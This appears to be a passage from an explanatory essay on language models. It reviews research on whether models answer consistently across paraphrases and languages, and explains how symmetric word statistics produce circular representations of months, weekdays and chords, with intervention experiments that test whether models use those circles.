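Accuracy alone makes a model more consistent, because two right answers agree. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore sorts answer pairs into those with two right answers, two wrong answers, or one of each, and compares methods only within each group. If a question has a single correct answer, pairs with two right answers always agree and mixed pairs never do, so only pairs with two wrong answers can show anything beyond accuracy.

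Ohmer and colleagues likewise consider shared mistakes better evidence of a common representation than shared successes. A model could learn a right answer separately from English and German texts, but it is less likely to make the same mistake in both languages by coincidence. They found that GPT-3.5 was less consistent when its English answer was wrong, which suggests that it had learned some of the right answers separately in each language.

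Making the same mistake in two languages is stronger evidence of a common representation when there are more possible mistakes. PAWS-X questions have only one wrong answer, so a misleading pair of sentences could produce the same error in both languages without a common representation. Naming Marrakesh in both German and English is stronger evidence because there are many other cities the model could have named, though German and English texts may share the misconception.

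Even perfect consistency would not prove that a model has a concept of meaning independent of language, because it could have mastered each form separately. *Testing "True" Language Understanding in LLMs*, another online proposal, tries to rule out this possibility with two invented languages. A model would learn both without seeing any translations and then have to translate between them. For example, it would have to work out that "zix-kol" and "nare-tup" both mean a red circle.

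Symmetry limits this test too. If red and blue play the same role in all the texts, swapping them leaves the relations between concepts unchanged, so the texts don't determine whether "zix" corresponds to the other language's word for red or its word for blue. To match the words correctly, the model would need pictures or texts in which red and blue relate differently to other concepts.

### Consistency in current models

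Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions. Paraphrasing usually changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 points. But for some models, on as many as 23% of the questions, the usual answer to the paraphrases was right when the original answer was wrong, or wrong when it was right, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets received conflicting answers. Gains and losses largely cancelled out, as they did with the renamed variables in the previous section.

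Newer models handle simple rewording well. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote four variations of each of 350 logic questions. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, and it answered the same share correctly in both the original and the passive voice. It got all five versions right for only 86.6% of the questions, mainly because of changes to the logical form, such as stacked negations. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent model families gave the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. With so few pairs, the true rates could be up to about 20 points lower.

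Translating a question still changes some models' answers much more than others'. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, had models vote on 48 Swiss referenda in German, French, Italian and Romansh, using the government's own text in each language. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 97.9% of the referenda, Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, Grok 4.20 on 83.3%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58.3% and Mistral Large on 50.0%.

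Grok's score is inflated because it voted no on at least 83% of the referenda in every language. Even if its votes in the four languages had been unrelated, they would all have agreed about 61% of the time. For GPT-5.4, which voted yes almost half the time, the figure is about 13%. But GPT-5.4's German votes matched the real outcome of 97.9% of the referenda. It may have reproduced some results from its training data, in which case its answers would agree across languages whether or not it had understood the texts.

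*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that made models' answers much more consistent within and across languages. After training, repeated answers in one language still agreed more often than answers in different languages.

### Who decides what counts as the same

The LessWrong post lets the people in charge decide which differences are mere details. This is easy for a question about the capital of Morocco, but harder for medical questions. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) notes that American guidelines for osteoporosis estimate fracture risk with a tool that uses about ten variables, while the tool used in German-speaking countries has more than fifty. A model that recommends different tools in English and German may be following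 the right guideline in each language.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals whether medical answers should be the same in every language or adapt to the culture associated with each language. At least 75% of anthropologists in each of three countries preferred adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany favoured consistency, while 57% in the United States favoured adaptation. The survey offered only these two options, although most people would probably want a drug's mechanism to be described the same way everywhere and screening advice to follow local rules.

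However, cultural adaptation does not explain all differences between languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgments of 13 open-weight models with those of native speakers of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Models that had adapted to each community should not have done so much worse in Arabic and Hindi. In the Swiss experiment, the differences between the models' German and French votes also did not follow the differences between German- and French-speaking voters.

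People may disagree about what a sentence means, even in logic. When Gu and Chen made GPT-5.4 reason at length, the share of questions about "all" and "some" it answered correctly in every version fell from 92% to 20%. It answered "cannot be determined" 119 times, and the benchmark counted every one of these answers as wrong. Some of them may reflect a different reading of "all". In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" does not imply that some unicorn is white, because there may be no unicorns, but in conversation we usually assume that the things we talk about exist.

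Test designers can remove some of this ambiguity by stating the context in the question, since language doesn't reliably indicate location. A question in Spanish may come from Madrid or Buenos Aires. If the English and German versions of a question are both about what the German guidelines recommend, cultural differences don't justify different answers.

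## Symmetric word statistics and the geometry inside language models

The tests so far compare a model's answers, but we can also examine how the model represents the things it answers about. If we treat the numbers that represent a word as a point in space, the points for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circle by a measurable symmetry in ordinary text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them.

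### From pair counts to waves

Raw counts do not have this symmetry, because writers mention some months more often than others. Karkada and colleagues therefore compare each count with chance. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more. They define

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

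This is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. The comparison with chance removes most of the effect of unequal word frequencies. What remains for the months is approximately

Mᵢⱼ = C(d),

where d is the interval between months i and j, counted around the year so that December and January are one month apart. If we move both months forward by the same amount, the entry stays the same. The 12 × 12 table is therefore circulant, like the weights of a shift-equivariant layer.

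The theory applies to word embeddings, which are simpler than language models and give each word the same vector in every context. Common training methods choose these vectors so that the dot product of the vectors for words i and j approximately matches Mᵢⱼ. The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of M, which are vectors that M multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's entry in one eigenvector times the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue, and the coordinates are ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

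The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves. To see this for the months, we number them from m = 0 to 11 and multiply row m of the table by the wave cos(30°km), where k is the number of cycles per year:

Σ C(d) cos(30°k(m + d)) = λₖ cos(30°km), with λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(30°kd).

Both sums run over d from 0 to 11. Expanding the cosine on the left also gives sine terms, but these cancel because intervals of d and 12 − d have the same C. The same calculation works for the wave sin(30°km), which has the same eigenvalue. The waves therefore come in pairs, and each pair places month m at

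(rₖ cos(30°km), rₖ sin(30°km)),

where the radius rₖ is proportional to √λₖ. These points lie on a circle.

Suppose C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. The eigenvalues are 1.98 for one cycle per year, 0.98 for two and 0.61 for three. The one-cycle wave has the largest of these because C changes smoothly with separation, so the calendar circle is the most prominent pattern. A wave with zero cycles gives every month the same coordinate, so subtracting the average vector removes it.

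### One month forward

Moving forward one month rotates the leading pair of coordinates by 30°. If January is at (1, 0), February is at (0.87, 0.5) and April is at (0, 1), and after twelve steps we are back at January. Let f(x) be the leading pair for month x, and let g move a month forward by one. Then f(gx) = g f(x), where g on the right is a rotation by 30°, so the model's internal representation of the months is equivariant. The next pair rotates by 60° per month. Plotting one of its coordinates as height above the circle gives a saddle shape that researchers compare to a Pringle crisp.

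A matching rule alone would be weak evidence of calendar structure, as we saw with the table of random image codes. Twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length would also have one, although they contain no information about the calendar. The evidence for calendar structure is that a few coordinates contain most of the variation and that one rotation, by an angle the theory fixes in advance, fits all twelve steps.

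### Fits to embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and found the predicted circle. They also found it in the internal activity of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B after prompts such as "The month of the year is January". When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

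The word "may" is an exception because it is usually a verb, which moves its vector off the circle. Gemma also misplaced "may" when the prompt contained only the month, but with the longer prompt the distortion faded in later layers. Unlike a word embedding, which has only one vector for both meanings, a language model can use context to separate them.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the angles on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. They kept only the 16% of occurrences of "may" that seemed to mean the month. The median step was 31° in the leading pair and 66° in the next, close to the predicted 30° and 60°. The interval alone explained 87% of the variation in the table. The symmetry is only approximate. Exact symmetry would make the two leading eigenvalues equal, but they were 2.17 and 1.59, which stretches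 the circle by about 17% in one direction.

Years behave differently because history does not repeat in a cycle. The table for the years from 1700 to 2020 still depends mainly on the interval, but the shifts do not wrap round, so they no longer form a group acting on these years. The situation resembles the row of four numbers that lost a value at the edge when we shifted it. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for an excess that falls off exponentially with the interval, over a typical range σ. The coordinates are again waves, with amplitudes

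aₖ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)),

but their frequencies k are not whole multiples of a basic frequency, so the curve does not close. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes and give the curve its overall shape, while faster ones add ripples.

Wikipedia embeddings had this open curve, with kinks at the years of the two world wars. So many articles discuss those years that the interval between them no longer determines how often they appear together. In Gemma, years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had more similar representations than the theory predicts, because the model tokenizes each digit separately.

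The theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues therefore predict the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not their absolute size.

### A circle without month pairs

The months still formed a circle in the right order even after Karkada and colleagues removed the data on which months appear together. They describe the test as removing all sentences that contain two months, but they edited the table M, setting every entry for a pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance. They then built new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. In these embeddings, the dot products between months closely matched the deleted entries.

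Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. Suppose that each such word i has a peak time of year tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is largest at the peak and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once we know the time of year, then averaging over the year gives

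P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) g(u + Δ) over the year. The excess again depends only on the interval, but now for all seasonal words and not just the months. The time of year is a latent variable, one that affects the text without appearing as a word in it.

This also explains why the edit does so little damage. If there are 1,200 seasonal words, the edit affects 144 of 1,440,000 entries, or one in 10,000. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the size of the edit stays the same. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the edited zeros exactly, but one with far fewer dimensions has to rely on the patterns that many words share.

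Adding ten strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. This is good evidence that the added words need to be seasonal.

### Chords and other groups

Storan and colleagues extend the result from cyclic shifts to other groups. Their theorem uses representations, which assign a matrix to each transformation in a group so that combining two transformations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. A representation is irreducible if we cannot split it into smaller independent ones. Suppose a family of words has exactly one word for each member of a group, and M stays the same when the group acts on both words of every pair. Then the words' coordinates are entries of the matrices in the group's irreducible representations. For the months, these matrices are the rotations by multiples of 30°.

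Their main example outside the cyclic groups is the set of 24 major and minor chords in Western music. A transposition moves a chord up or down by some number of semitones. An inversion turns a chord's pattern of notes upside down, which makes a major chord minor and vice versa. The order of these operations matters, because moving a chord up and then inverting it gives a different result from inverting it first.

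The researchers counted which chords appear near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. A table that obeys both kinds of symmetry has 19 free numbers instead of 300, but it explained 82% of the variation in the real table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained as much. The theory predicts two circles of equal radius in the same plane, one for major chords and one for minor chords, and in each pair of coordinates a semitone is a rotation by a fixed multiple of 30°.

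The corpus, rather than the group, determines which multiple comes first. In the chorales it was 150° per semitone. A fifth is seven semitones, and 7 × 150° = 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Neighbours on the circle are therefore a fifth apart, forming the circle of fifths that musicians use to describe related keys. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.98, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.40 for randomly relabelled chords. In ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, the average similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.91.

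The researchers chose months and chords because their statistics are symmetric, which makes them favourable cases. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many word families will have no such symmetry. The theorem also covers only word embeddings, so its usefulness for transformers depends on how well it fits them in practice.

### From next-token probabilities to representations

Language models learn to predict the next token rather than fit a table of pair counts. Du, He and Su (2026) give a separate argument that covers this kind of training in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*. For example, the next word after "A project starts on Monday and finishes on" might be "Tuesday" in 50% of cases, "Wednesday" in 30% and "Thursday" in 20%. If moving the start day forward by one always moves these probabilities forward by one day, the 7 × 7 table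 of target probabilities is circulant.

Du and colleagues simplify the model by treating two things as free to take any values within a size limit. One is the vector that the last layer produces for each context, and the other is the vector of output weights for each weekday. The dot product of the two is the score that becomes a probability. They prove that the best solution has the same symmetry as the targets:

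1. Although many sets of vectors are equally good, they all give the same table of scores.
2. If we shift both the starting days and the answers by one day, the targets and the training loss stay the same, so the shifted table of scores is also a best solution.
3. There is only one best table, so the shift must leave it unchanged, which means that it is circulant.

The dot products among the seven context vectors, and among the seven weight vectors, therefore also depend only on the interval between days. Du and colleagues call this symmetry transfer. Step 2 requires every starting day to be equally common. If writers mention projects that start on Monday more often than projects that start on Sunday, the shifted table may have a different loss, and the proof no longer applies.

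If the symmetry group is larger, so that every permutation of a set of words leaves the targets unchanged, the weight vectors have equal lengths and the angle between every pair is the same. For five such words, the cosine of that angle is −1/4. Each word is equally close to all the others, so the words are not arranged in a circle.

Du and colleagues report approximate versions of both patterns in three open-weight models, including RWKV7, which is not a transformer. They used kitchen utensils for the interchangeable words and weekdays for the cycle. But their measure for weekdays checks only whether the table of dot products is circulant, and a model that treated all seven days as interchangeable would also pass. Showing that a model has learned the order of the days also requires dot products that vary with the interval between days, as they do for points on a circle.

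### A circle without the ability to use it

A word embedding is a lookup table and can't add two months to April, yet its vectors for the months form a circle. The circle alone therefore does not show that a language model reasons with the calendar. The same applies when researchers use a linear formula to read the year of an event from a model's internal activity, because Karkada and colleagues prove that coordinates made of waves also allow this.

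In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent weekdays and months in circles. They then asked models to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
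| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Always giving the same answer | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 had the circles but did no better than a program that ignores the question.

Word statistics can even produce a map of the sky. Other researchers had found that language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their real positions. Storan and colleagues built simple embeddings from four old stargazing guides with 131,000 tokens in total. The embeddings' average cosine similarity with the real positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for the 123-billion-parameter model Mistral Large 2. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would have closed the gap.

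### Changing the position on the circle

To find out whether a model uses the circle, we have to change the model's position on it and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Engels and colleagues did this with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B:

1. They took the hidden activity at the word "Monday" and fitted a linear map from it to a circle with seven equally spaced days.
2. They replaced Monday's point on the circle with that of another day, such as Thursday.
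3. They set the rest of the activity at that word to its average over all the questions, so that it no longer identified the day.
4. They let the model finish and compared its scores for the original answer and for the answer that would be right for Thursday.

In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing all the activity at that word with activity from a question about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.58 higher on average than the original, a difference that makes an answer about 13 times as probable. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the information about the day to the end of the prompt.

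A linear map fitted to known days might pick out a pattern that the model does not use, so the researchers repeated the test with a circle they had found without labelling the days. They had found it in layer 8 of Mistral with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden activity into many parts, few of which are active at a time. This circle worked nearly as well in layer 8 as the fitted one, with a difference of 2.01. It also worked in layer 6, with a difference of 2.32, whereas the circle fitted to known days in layer 8 had no effect in layer 6. The autoencoder seems to have found a more stable feature of the model.

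This experiment tests the equivariance of the remaining layers. If we rotate the hidden position by a seventh of a turn, the answer should move one day forward. We can also rotate a hidden position by any angle, whereas we cannot change a token by a small amount. The points between the days have a meaning too. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "Monday" does, and "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday. When Engels and colleagues moved the position across a grid of points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

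These interventions show that the position on the circle is enough to change the answer. They do not show that the model normally uses only this position, since the researchers removed everything else, or that it adds days by rotating the circle. Mistral and Llama could hardly solve the same problems when written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". Feucht and colleagues (2026), cited by Karkada and colleagues, report that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. A model might therefore read the month from a circle, add the numbers in another way and then convert the sum back into a month.

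*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. If lines have room for 80 characters and the current one already has 74, an eight-letter word has to go on the next line. The model receives tokens, so it has to work out the number of characters itself. It represents this number as a position on an open curve, and attention heads turn the curve so that the model can compare the position with the line width. Interventions on the model's internal activity supported this account. This is stronger evidence of learned structure than the circle of months, because no word in the text states the running count, so a table with one fixed vector per word could not contain it.
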